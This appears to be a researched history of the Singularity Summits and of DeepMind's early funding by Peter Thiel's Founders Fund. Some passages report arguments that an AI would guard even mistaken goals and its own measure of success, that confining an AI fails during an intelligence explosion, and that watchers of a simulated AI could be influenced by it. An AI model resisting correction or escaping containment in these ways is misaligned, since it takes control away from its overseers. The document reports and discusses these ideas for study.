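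Salamon also answered three common hopes. The first was that an AI might keep humans as trading partners, but she replied that it could probably design better ones from the same atoms. The second was that it might ignore us as we ignore ants, but she said people have left less of nature alone as they have learned to do more with it. The third was that it might absorb our culture, but she noted that a designer can also scrap old code and start again. Salamon did not think confining an AI would work once an intelligence explosion was under way. She said engineers would have to build a mind that wanted the right things from the start, just as a bridge builder needs one predictable bridge, not a theory of all possible bridges. Khan thought she rushed the end of the talk, which dealt with control.

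Yudkowsky returned to Friendly AI in 2011 with a talk on its open problems. The problem of stable goals shows why the field had so many. Omohundro argued that an AI has good reason to keep its goals. But it also needs a way to check that a smarter successor will share them. And if its designers gave it the wrong goals by mistake, it will protect those goals just as firmly.

Other speakers warned of more ordinary dangers. In 2008 Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, said that robots would take over the jobs of shop assistants, drivers, builders and teachers, according to the eyewitness report *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008). In 2009 Thiel worried about too little technology. According to Khan, he told the audience that forecasts of economic growth assume a flow of inventions that might not arrive. He said the world had changed far less than the science fiction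 of the 1950s predicted, and that American median wages had stagnated since 1973. Someone who believes this has a reason to fund ambitious technology companies, and Salamon's case contains no direct answer to this argument.

### How to build a general intelligence

Marcus Hutter, who spoke the same weekend, had a mathematical definition of a perfect agent, called AIXI. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and then acts. It isn't told what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that would have produced all its observations and rewards so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, following Ockham's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much.

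To choose an action, AIXI works out what each program predicts will follow, adds up the future rewards, and multiplies the total by the program's weight. It assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest weighted total. No computer can run this calculation, because there is no general way to find out what every program will eventually do. AIXI is therefore a standard for judging designs. Hutter's talk also covered a practical method for reducing a real problem to a smaller one that a machine could handle.

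A blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who seriously doubted the whole framework, reported Hutter's claim that AIXI could be used to predict whether an advanced AI would want to take drugs, reproduce, kill itself or improve itself. Hutter also pointed out that if there is an optimal agent, there is an upper limit on intelligence, which might be lower than believers in the singularity expect. Salamon had used AIXI to suggest the opposite that morning. She told the audience that such a mind could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium, and that it was further above people than people are above cats. The formula partly supports both views. It implies a limit on intelligence but does not show how close to that limit a buildable machine could get.

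Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity was meant for machines with limited computing power. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives it as four instructions for a learning system:

1. Store everything you experience. He estimated that a human brain has room for about 100,000 bits a second over a lifetime, enough for a film of reasonable quality.
2. Keep looking for patterns that let you describe this record in fewer bits.
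3. Reward yourself in proportion to the bits you save.
4. Choose the actions that you expect to bring the most such reward.

In this theory, the faster something's description is getting shorter, the more interesting it is. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress. Random static is also boring, although every frame is new, because no amount of study will shorten its description. Newton's law of gravity was a discovery because one short rule replaced separate records of countless falling apples. Schmidhuber extended the idea to art, music and jokes, and Khan called the talk probably his favourite of 2009. The theory's practical use is to make a machine keep learning when outside rewards are rare. Schmidhuber assumed that better explanations help a machine reach its other goals, and did not address the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

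Goertzel had an engineering plan for AGI. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) summarises his 2007 talk. An AGI must be able to apply what it learns in one setting to another, and Goertzel proposed raising young AIs in virtual worlds, where their builders would avoid the constant trouble with physical sensors and motors. In 2008 he presented OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. According to The New Atlantis, in 2009 he described combining existing approaches and noted that his countdown to a positive singularity had fallen from ten years in 2006 to seven. No positive singularity had occurred when the countdown ended in 2016.

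In 2007, Sam Adams of IBM described Joshua Blue, a project to reproduce a child's mental development from birth to about age three. A child notices that two events happen together and stores the coincidence, like a superstition, before knowing whether one caused the other. Later the brain prunes useless connections, so Adams thought an AI would also need to forget. IBM had put the project on hold, and Adams told the audience he would rather wait for better hardware even if the company had been fully funding the project.

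According to Corwin, Barney Pell spoke that year about funding and why companies avoid AGI even if they believe in it. He said that AGI is hard, nobody can say when it will make money, and a firm with one product usually needs only a narrow system that does one job well. Pell claimed that most AI researchers nevertheless expected that, within a hundred years, machines would be able to do the jobs high-school students get. He thought funding would come once general abilities became "essential to product value", and expected this to happen in military robots, video games and search. His own example was Powerset, which was building a search engine meant to read and understand every sentence on the web.

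Under this plan, a company would work toward AGI by building products that customers already wanted. Pell's argument also suggests that only an investor who did not need to know when the returns would come might fund AGI directly, without a product.

### The doubters and the replies they met

Rodney Brooks opened the 2007 Summit by accepting that AGI would come. "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'," he told the audience, according to the blogger goatchurch (2007) in *The Panasonic Professor*. But he disagreed with how people imagined its arrival. Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloons in 1783, he argued, could not have foreseen aircraft noise or crowded skies. Hollywood similarly imagines today's world with one addition, such as a superintelligent robot. Brooks expected that by the time AGI appeared, people would have brain implants and would have lived with robots for decades, so there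 might be no clear line between "us" and "them".

Corwin reported in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007* that Brooks thought nobody would create an AGI by accident, any more than someone might accidentally build a 747 in the back yard. Brooks also mentioned that an AI might regard people as we regard chipmunks, and he wondered whether humans were clever enough to build an AGI. Because his company, iRobot, supplied the armed forces, he was also asked about military work. He called for governments to amend the Geneva Conventions with rules on robots that choose their own targets.

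Peter Norvig also expected AGI to arrive gradually. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), which describes his talk at the same conference, he saw progress as a long series of gains of one or two per cent. He compared AGI to "artificial general space exploration", a field that advances on many fronts without a single moment of arrival.

Yudkowsky spoke straight after Brooks and in effect replied that people can adapt alongside machines only while the machines improve at a human pace, which a chain reaction of improvements would end. Neither could show whether one would start. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, the philosopher David Chalmers later answered a critic who had a doubt like Brooks's about human cleverness. He pointed out that engineers might copy a brain, or let programs evolve, without first understanding how intelligence works.

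Douglas Hofstadter had taken the subject seriously for longer than most of the speakers, and had held symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. According to the announcement of the first Summit, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, his question was how likely it was that a network of "superminds" would eclipse or absorb humanity within a few decades. The year before, he had written that he distrusted forecasts of that length, especially ones based on the growth of computing power. Chalmers, once a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory, shared his doubts about forecasting from hardware. In *The Singularity* (2010), he wrote that the main obstacle was software and that "no-one has come close" to the right algorithms, so he allowed centuries for what others expected within decades.

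A few months before his 2008 debate with Kurzweil, the journalist John Horgan wrote about consciousness for a special report on the singularity by IEEE, the engineers' professional body. He argued that the brain was far too complex to reproduce soon, because neuroscientists had not worked out how its signals encode thoughts. This challenged Kurzweil, who based his date for human-level AI partly on copying the brain. Kurzweil devoted a 2009 talk to his critics, and Khan summed it up as the law of accelerating returns with updated charts. The charts answer only part of Horgan's objection, because faster computers would help to run a copy of the brain, but researchers would still need to know what to copy. His objection does not apply to designs such as Hutter's or Goertzel's, which do not copy the brain.

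In 2010 the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski and the cell biologist Dennis Bray debated whether people would soon emulate living systems realistically. Sejnowski had given a talk called "Reverse-engineering brains is within reach", and Bray one on what cells can do that robots can't. Bray had argued in his 2009 book *Wetware* that a single cell computes with its proteins. If that kind of computation matters to thought, an emulation would have to include the chemistry inside each neuron as well as the connections between neurons. Chalmers guessed that scientists would simulate cells and their connections by 2100, and allowed another century for whatever else inside the neurons matters and a third century for the body and its surroundings.

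### Which ideas moved from the stage into print?

Most of the main ideas were in print before anyone presented them at a Summit.

| Idea | Summit talk | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Bostrom, 2006 | His own paper, a few years earlier | – |
| Intelligence explosion | Yudkowsky, 2006 | Good's article, 1965 | Yudkowsky's technical report, 2013 |
| Three schools of thought | Yudkowsky, 2007 | The separate meanings, but not this division of them | Blog post, September 2007 |
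| Drives of self-improving AI | Omohundro, 2007 | A paper with the full argument | Conference paper, 2008 |
| AIXI | Hutter, 2009 | Book, 2005 | – |
| Curiosity as compression progress | Schmidhuber, 2009 | Papers from 1990 onwards | – |
| The singularity argument in numbered premises | Chalmers, 2009 | Good's article and online essays | Journal article, 2010 |

Hutter and Schmidhuber used the Summit to explain finished work to a wider public. Hutter had been developing his theory since 2000, according to IDSIA's *Two talks by Prof Markus Hutter* (2009), and had lectured on general learning agents in Switzerland that June. Salamon also drew on existing arguments, by Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro, and in 2012 she and Muehlhauser published a chapter covering much of the same material. In his report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky examines how much a mind gains by using its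 intelligence to become more intelligent, a question the chain-reaction comparison leaves open. The report appeared seven years after his first Summit talk, so the talk is not an obvious cause.

The division into three schools is the strongest candidate for an idea first presented at the Summit. MIRI dates the blog version to 30 September 2007, three weeks after the talk. Chalmers called the division "a useful taxonomy" in a footnote to his academic journal article.

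Omohundro told the Summit audience that he had already written his paper. He posted its abstract on 5 October 2007 and spoke on self-improving AI at Stanford on 24 October. The following March, he presented a second paper, *The basic AI drives* (2008), at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis. It became the standard reference. Its abstract omits creativity, the most positive of the four drives, and adds that a system will protect how it measures its own success. The Summit gave Omohundro an early public hearing, but he had two others within six months and would very likely have published anyway.

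Chalmers's 2009 talk, "Simulation and the singularity", is the clearest example of a Summit talk that led to a paper. It explored creating AI inside a simulated world and keeping it from affecting ours until we know whether it is safe, an idea that a blogger's write-up called *The Leakproof Singularity* (2009). The difficulty is that watching the simulation is itself a leak, because what the watchers see can influence them.

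The journal article divides the case for a singularity into three premises: there will be human-level AI; it will soon lead to what Chalmers called AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than any human; and AI+ will soon lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only if no "defeater" intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. After an early version of the talk, one philosopher had complained that Chalmers would not say what the terms meant, so the definitions were an improvement. Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing briefly that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would count as AI.

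Chalmers wrote in the article's first footnote that he had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, and that the invitation to the 2009 Summit "spurred" him to think further about them. He thanked people he had talked to at the Summit, and named Hutter and Vassar among those who commented on the draft. In his later reply, he added that he began thinking about an intelligence explosion in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s, argued against Brooks on Australian television in 1996 that one was possible, and found the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997.

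Chalmers had met these ideas before the Summit, partly through the people who would later run it. The Summit gave him a reason to work on them, after well over a decade without publishing an article on the subject, and then an audience to try his argument on. He lectured on the argument at Oxford in May 2010, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his article that year.

The journal then published 26 commentaries. Six of the commentators had spoken at Summits: Bostrom, Goertzel, Hanson, Hutter, Kurzweil and Schmidhuber. Chalmers counted about four commentaries that wholeheartedly endorsed a singularity, eleven that leaned towards it or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it. Only three of those seven engaged with his premises in detail. In one of the three, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller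 improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as an improvement of at least some fixed size. This answers the mathematical objection, but he conceded that someone could still doubt that the steps will stay that large.

McDermott also thought environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved attention more than a singularity did. Chalmers answered that even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century would justify about a hundred people thinking hard about it, leaving millions free to work on the environment.

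## How did DeepMind's founders come to meet Peter Thiel in 2010?

DeepMind's founders reached Thiel through Shane Legg, who had first heard Yudkowsky speak ten years before giving his own talk at the Summit. Demis Hassabis, who became the company's chief executive, was "never part of the Singularity crowd", his biographer Sebastian Mallaby wrote in *The Infinity Machine* (2026; quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*).

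### Legg's ties to the Singularity Institute

In 2000 Legg, a New Zealander, heard Yudkowsky speak at Ben Goertzel's AI company. He later wrote a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, supervised by Marcus Hutter, and won a cash prize from the Singularity Institute for his research. The blogger millicosm, in *Book Review*, credits Legg with popularising the term "artificial general intelligence" and calls him Hassabis's link to the circle around Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky.

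Legg disagreed with the institute about strategy. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that a project that insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to win the race, and shortly before co-founding DeepMind he described an alternative. A parent organisation would act like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that got nowhere, while developing general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible. The plan depended on people noticing the progress early enough to act, and anyone who expected a sudden intelligence explosion would doubt that they could. Despite the disagreement, Yudkowsky wrote years later that he was more positive about Legg than about Hassabis, but that he didn't have the impression Legg was in charge.

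On 31 October 2009, four weeks after that year's Summit, Legg was due to give a talk on machine superintelligence. In his summary for dw2blog's *Machine super intelligence 31st October* (2009), he asked what had happened to the field's original aim of building an intelligent machine, and whether anyone had made progress in understanding what intelligence is. This is probably the speech that Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss "caused the foundation of DeepMind", in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. As Mallaby described the video, Legg said that better algorithms, more data and faster computers would bring superintelligence by 2030, then added with an excited smile that people might not be able to control it. When an audience member objected that he had described a threat to humanity without offering a remedy, Legg repeated the question of how to stop it and giggled. Mallaby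 took the laughter as a human reaction to an idea too absurd to contemplate.

It is probably too strong to say that the Summit caused DeepMind's founding, because by Mallaby's account Hassabis had wanted to build AI since he was about 17. He had been one of the world's best junior chess players, wrote the software for the hit computer game Theme Park as a teenager, and started a games studio called Elixir soon after leaving Cambridge. His first attempt to raise money, in London in the late 1990s, went badly. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that one venture capitalist took Hassabis to lunch, gave him far too much to drink, and offered him a job as a currency trader because he played chess. Elixir later failed, largely because Hassabis demanded more of its engineers than they could deliver.

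In 2005 Hassabis turned to AGI and decided to take a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. He met Legg at University College London (UCL), where both were doing research. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had more practical interests. Of the three, only Legg had a long history of talking to the Summit's hosts.

### How far had the plan got by August 2010?

The British company register dates DeepMind's incorporation to 23 September 2010, nearly six weeks after Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Summit. The company's first name was Friars 2022 Limited, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Its only director at first was a Cambridge solicitor, so it was most likely a ready-made shell that a law firm passed on to the founders. The dates below also draw on Companies House's *People for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* and *Filing history for DEEPMIND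 TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 August 2010 | Hassabis and Legg speak at the Summit |
| 23 September 2010 | Friars 2022 Limited comes into existence |
| 15 November 2010 | The company changes its name to DeepMind Technologies |
| 7 December 2010 | Hassabis becomes director and Suleyman secretary |
| 22 December 2010 | The company issues shares |
| 23 February 2011 | Luke Nosek of Founders Fund and the financier David Gammon join the board |
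| 25 February 2011 | The company issues more shares |
| 23 December 2011 | Gammon leaves the board; Legg, Suleyman and Jaan Tallinn join it |
| 28 December 2011 to 24 February 2012 | Three further share issues |

Hassabis and Legg were clearly working towards a company well before they had one. Cade Metz, Karen Weise and colleagues (2023) report in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article, that Hassabis and two colleagues were looking for money in 2010 to start building AGI. Hassabis told the reporters he had prepared for his meeting with Thiel for a year. Taken literally, that means he started preparing in about August 2009, two months before Legg's talk, but "a year" is a round number, so the talk may have come first.

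The founders had also approached other potential investors. A passage from Mallaby's book that Ferriss read out describes Gammon as the closest Hassabis had come to finding a real investor. Explaining his interest, Gammon told Mallaby that AGI had "a deeply religious aspect", because building it meant finding God's algorithm.

In public Hassabis still presented himself as a scientist. Two days before his talk, he said in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) that his group at UCL planned to put the brain's algorithms into an AGI system. He did not mention a company. So in August 2010 the founders could offer Thiel a research plan and the people to carry it out, but no shares to buy.

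### The two talks

On Saturday 14 August, Hassabis gave a talk titled "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". According to JPT's *DeepMind and Google*, he stalled before saying "AGI" when he introduced his topic as approaches to building it. He had reason to hesitate, since respectable researchers still rarely admitted that they wanted to build AGI.

Hassabis had explained the approach to the Kurzweil Library. A brain can be studied at several levels. The lowest level consists of the chemicals, synapses and electrical spikes that neurons use to signal to each other. Higher levels consist of the procedures those parts carry out, such as the steps that lead from seeing an image to thinking about what is in it. Hassabis wanted to discover the procedures and then write them for a computer, in whatever form suited silicon. He thought it "crazy to ignore the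 brain" as a blueprint, but saw no reason to copy features that exist only because the brain is made of cells.

This placed him between two groups who had spoken at the Summits. Kurzweil and others expected AGI to come partly from copying the brain in detail. Hassabis gave IBM's SyNAPSE and the Swiss Blue Brain project as examples of this method, and estimated that it was at least 50 years from success. At the other extreme, Hutter had defined a perfect agent without reference to brains. Hassabis's position also partly answered John Horgan's objection that nobody knew how the brain's signals encode thoughts. Hassabis agreed, but said that brain imaging and recordings from single cells could help to find out.

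The weakness was that Hassabis did not yet have the algorithms. His best example was HMAX, a model of visual recognition by Tomaso Poggio of MIT, but recognising an object is only the first part of the problem. Hassabis himself said that no good learning method could get from perception to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He was therefore presenting a way to search for a design, which would need several years of outside funding.

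Legg's talk was titled "Universal measures of intelligence", according to *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010). Legg was proposing how to tell whether a machine was intelligent, while Hassabis was proposing how to look for one. Legg built on his work with Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took well-known expert definitions of human intelligence, extracted their essential features and expressed these mathematically. Their earlier paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), defines intelligence in words as an agent's "general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

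An environment can be anything in which an agent acts and receives rewards, such as a maze, a market or a game of chess. The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, by the same rule Hutter used to weight programs in AIXI.

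A small example shows how the measure rewards breadth. Suppose there were only three environments, the third being chess, and their shortest programs had 3, 5 and 8 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/256. A machine that earns the full reward in chess and nothing elsewhere would score 1/256, or about 0.004. An agent that earns half the possible reward in all three would score about 0.08, making it about twenty times as intelligent by this measure, even though it plays worse chess.

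Nobody can calculate the real score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding the shortest program for each. Legg therefore presented the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test that approximates it. An attendee's account, Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying artificial intelligence* (2010), calls the talk the most interesting of the Summit. According to it, the test could automatically run an AI program through more than 1,000 environments. Legg had tried it on at least a practical approximation of AIXI that replaces the impossible calculation with random sampling. He did not say exactly which environments belonged in the set, since explaining that would take a 50-page paper, and he admitted that he had done much of the work in the previous week.

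The missing detail matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A different language gives the environments different weights and may reverse the ranking of two agents. The measure also counts success at whatever goals an environment rewards. A machine could therefore score highly and still have goals that are terrible for people, a possibility Salamon had described at the previous year's Summit.

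Legg also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence with Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby. Legg and Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, had been arguing with each other for at least two years. It is not known whether either of them mentioned a future company on the panel.

### The party and the pitch

Thiel was not on the 2010 Summit's programme, so the founders had to meet him elsewhere. According to Metz and colleagues, Hassabis went to a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco town house, where he saw a chessboard in the living room and Yudkowsky introduced him to Thiel.

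Hassabis had decided in advance to talk about chess. He told the reporters that he knew Thiel loved the game and thought it would be his "unique hook in". Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Hassabis opened by saying chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Players usually value the two pieces about equally, but they move differently, and which player has which piece can strongly affect a game. Thiel was a strong player and would have had opinions on this. He must also have been used to strangers at parties describing their companies, but Hassabis did not mention his. Metz had told much the same story in his book *Genius Makers* (2021).

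Thiel invited Hassabis back for the next day, when Hassabis made the real pitch. He recalled giving investors this business plan that year: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else" (McDowell, 2026). He added that people were quite confused, but that the founders meant it.

Such a plan would put off most investors, for the reasons Barney Pell had given at the 2007 Summit, and DeepMind's founders were not offering a product. They needed someone who already thought AGI possible, could afford to lose the money, and did not mind what other investors thought. Thiel was probably one of the best candidates, because he had been funding the Singularity Institute since 2006 and had complained at the 2009 Summit that the world had too few new inventions.

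The founders were open about their worries about AI. According to Metz and colleagues, they believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman saw no contradiction in building a technology he thought dangerous, since he aimed to get the benefits and reduce the harm. Thiel had made a related argument in 2007 against giving up dangerous technologies. The institute's staff took the risks seriously and its largest donor wanted to go faster, so a company that promised safety and faster progress could appeal to both.

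### Where the accounts differ

The sources for these accounts had different access to the events. Metz and colleagues spoke to more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs for an article about the whole AI industry, and they quote Hassabis and Suleyman on DeepMind's beginnings. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, and he also interviewed Thiel and Gammon. Yudkowsky took part in the events, and he and Nate Soares recount the introduction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book that argues against building superintelligence.

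The accounts agree that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. In millicosm's summary of Mallaby's book, Legg had brought the founders to the Summit and introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky. The New York Times article leaves out Legg's introduction, but it fits with his having known Yudkowsky for ten years. Yudkowsky's testimony could be self-serving, because it makes him important. But it is also awkward for him to admit, given his disapproval of companies that build AGI, and the other accounts support it.

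The accounts differ about where Hassabis and Thiel first spoke. Mallaby said at his book launch that Hassabis met Thiel at the Summit and went to his house the next day. Metz and colleagues put the first meeting at the house, during the party. Their version is probably more reliable, because they describe the room and quote Hassabis about the meeting, whereas Mallaby was compressing a long story for an audience. The Summit brought the founders to San Francisco and gave them a reason to be in Thiel's company, but if the first meeting was at the party, their talks may have had little to do with his interest. No account says that he heard either talk.

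The chess story probably depends on Hassabis's memory, even when other writers repeat it. He has told it often, and it suits him. It explains how he got a second conversation with Thiel, but a remark about bishops is very unlikely to be why Thiel invested in an AI company.

### How much did Founders Fund pay, and for how much of the company?

Metz and colleagues report that Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million. Mallaby gives a round figure of $2 million and says it bought half the company, which he values at $4 million. That valuation must include the new money, because $2 million invested in a company already worth $4 million would have bought only a third of it.

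Half may be slightly too high. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Founders Fund held 4,490,487 of its 16,406,358 shares, or about 27 per cent, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Hassabis had 3,435,605 shares, Suleyman 867,672 and Legg 736,406, about 5.04 million in total. If only the founders and the fund had owned shares after the first round, and none of them had bought or sold any since, the fund's first stake would have been 47 per cent. The fund bought more shares later, so its first stake was probably smaller, unless the founders also received new shares. Either way, the fund got a very large part of the company for a sum that Mallaby called derisively small.

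Among the founders, knowing the right people also did not lead to a larger stake in the company. Legg had the connection to Yudkowsky, but his holding was less than a quarter of Hassabis's, and he did not become a director until December 2011.

The deal took longer to complete than the story of a party and a pitch suggests. Nosek joined the board on 23 February 2011, and the company issued shares two days later, just over six months after the Summit. The fund most likely invested then, although the filings do not name the buyers and some of the money might have arrived with the December share issue. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders were building their machine by the autumn of 2010, which would mean that they started before most of the money came in.

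### Did Thiel or Nosek drive the investment?

According to the New York Times, Hassabis won over Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, who had worked with Thiel in PayPal's early days and was one of the first partners at Founders Fund. Nosek had pushed the firm to put more and more money into SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Mallaby told Ferriss that by 2010 Nosek was looking for the next Musk and thought he had found him in Hassabis.

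Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Mallaby says that both men recognised Hassabis as the kind of founder who would never give up. Thiel told Hassabis that most such entrepreneurs have one company in them, and that for Hassabis it was the company that would build AGI. But Hassabis refused to leave London, where Thiel and the other partners had little experience investing. Nosek offered to fly over for the board meetings, and Mallaby credits Nosek's enthusiasm with persuading Founders Fund to invest.

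The company register supports this. Nosek was a director from February 2011 until the sale in January 2014, and Thiel was never one. Nosek's directorship is better evidence than Thiel's absence, because Thiel generally doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of a partner's time and thought start-ups should succeed or fail on their own. Nosek took on regular travel from California to London that Thiel, his firm's senior partner, would have considered unnecessary.

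Founders Fund's rules made it easier for one enthusiast to get a deal approved. Most venture firms vote on investments, so a few doubtful partners can block one. Thiel disliked voting because he thought it would fill the portfolio with companies that nobody objected to, while a venture fund makes nearly all its profit from a few that look improbable at the start. He let partners act on strong conviction instead. An AI company in London with no product was the sort of proposal that partners would have voted down.

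The two versions are compatible if one separates the meeting from the deal. Hassabis went to San Francisco for Thiel, and Yudkowsky could introduce them because Thiel had been funding the Singularity Institute for four years. Nosek then did most of the work of turning Thiel's interest into an investment. Mallaby sometimes uses the shorter version. He told his launch audience, for example, that Hassabis took $2 million "out of Peter Thiel". He also said there was no plan B, which is hard to reconcile with his description of Gammon, who joined the board on the same day as Nosek. That description doesn't settle whether the founders could have raised enough without Thiel.

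### Why did the fund pull back by late 2012?

DeepMind sought a larger investment in each funding round, and the other partners at Founders Fund began to ask what it was going to sell. Its second round, the Series B, probably began in December 2011. Tallinn wrote in a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that his fund first invested in that round. He joined the board five days before the company issued new shares.

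Hassabis found the question maddening. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product or make it obsolete, so anyone who asked which one DeepMind was making had not understood what AGI meant. This was a reasonable argument about the long run, if one accepted that DeepMind would succeed. But the partners had to decide how much to pay for its shares now, and his answer gave them no way to judge whether the company was making progress. Legg's measure of intelligence might have helped them do that, though a rising score would not have shown when the company would earn anything.

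Mallaby says that Nosek came back excited from every board meeting in London, while his colleagues, who had not been there, stayed sceptical. Nosek kept promising support and assured Hassabis that Founders Fund would lead the next round, which meant setting the terms and normally investing the most. The fund declined to lead the Series C round at the last minute.

Accounts vary on how complete the refusal was. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Mallaby agreed with the suggestion that Thiel's partners eventually stopped investing. He was more precise with Ferriss, saying that the fund put money into the Series C but would not lead it. *Book review* reports from his book that Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Most likely, the fund made one last, smaller contribution and left the company to find its main backers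 elsewhere.

The reviewer understood "too expensive" but thought it bizarre to call AI mainstream in 2012. It wasn't mainstream for most of the public, but opinion was changing that autumn among the companies that could outbid Founders Fund. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students published striking results in image recognition and then auctioned their services. Metz and colleagues report that Baidu, Google and Microsoft bid against one another until Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million. That was about twenty times what Founders Fund had paid for its first stake in DeepMind, which had also entered the auction but dropped out early.

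For an investor with Thiel's method, the two complaints were nearly the same. He wanted to buy what others wrongly thought worthless, and once rich companies wanted AI researchers, the price of a company full of them would rise. His partners had nearly the opposite worry, that DeepMind still had nothing to sell. Neither objection concerned the dangers that Yudkowsky and Salamon had described at the Summits.

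According to millicosm, Hassabis was soon spending half his time looking for money in California, and he hated it. Nosek stayed on the board until Google took over the company on 24 January 2014.

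## Which other investors and founders passed through the Summits?

Jaan Tallinn joined DeepMind's board in December 2011, two months after he first appeared on a Summit programme. He may have met DeepMind's founders at the Summit, but he had known the conference's hosts since 2009 and could have met Hassabis through them. It is similarly hard to tell which connections most of the other investors and founders who spoke at the Summits made there. Two speakers on the same programme may never have met, and many of those who later worked together already knew each other.

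### How Tallinn came to the Summit

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped create the file-sharing program Kazaa in 2000 and Skype in 2003. He sold his Skype shares after eBay bought the company. In 2007 he was looking for something new to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. According to Popular Science, he then found more than 1,000 other pieces by Yudkowsky and spent most of a year reading them.

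Tallinn wrote a program to help him read Yudkowsky's posts, which he described to the physicist and podcaster Steve Hsu in April 2026. Yudkowsky was sharing the blog Overcoming Bias with Robin Hanson at the time, so the program extracted Yudkowsky's posts, sorted them by date, and noted which of his cryptic links were worth following. It also cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn eventually decided that he couldn't read as fast as Yudkowsky could write, and emailed him.

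Tallinn and Yudkowsky met in March 2009 and talked for four hours. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* places the meeting at a San Francisco airport restaurant, and Popular Science at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, the town beside the airport, so both probably mean the same place. Semafor describes Tallinn as a sceptic until the meeting, but Popular Science reports that the essays had already convinced him. It quotes an email in which he called preparing for AI that surpasses human intelligence "one of the top tasks for humanity". The email makes the Popular Science account more credible, because he wrote it before they met. After the meeting he gave the Singularity Institute $5,000, and by 2018 he had given it more than $600,000.

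Tallinn was therefore a donor more than two years before his first listed talk, "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe", in October 2011. Nathan Labenz, who opened the 2012 Summit, later remembered meeting Tallinn around 2010 and mentioned a Summit talk, but Tallinn isn't on the 2010 programme. If he was in the audience in August 2010, he was in the same hotel as DeepMind's founders. He told Hsu that he had known Hassabis since about 2011, which doesn't establish where they met.

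In his second talk, *Why Now?*, Tallinn (2012) used cartoons to tell the story of Fred, a programmer who learns from the television news that an intelligence explosion is coming and that programmers may decide the fate of the universe. Tallinn asked why anyone should happen to be alive at such a rare moment. He borrowed a comparison from Anna Salamon, in which someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in ten should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of one in 10^60 should suspect that they have misunderstood the rules.

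To explain the coincidence, Tallinn turned to an argument by Nick Bostrom that at least one of three things must be true:

1. Humanity is very likely to die out before it can simulate its own history in detail.
2. Civilisations that could run such simulations almost never do.
3. We are almost certainly living in one.

Tallinn found the first too pessimistic. He doubted the second because scientists already run large-scale simulations of the universe, and a superintelligence might need simulations to make predictions and plans. If superintelligences often simulate the years just before a singularity, then a great many people experience those years, and Fred's position is ordinary. Tallinn admitted that in an infinite universe every kind of experience occurs infinitely often, so it is unclear what "more common" means. But he argued that in practice people lose lotteries more often than they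 win them, so frequency must still matter.

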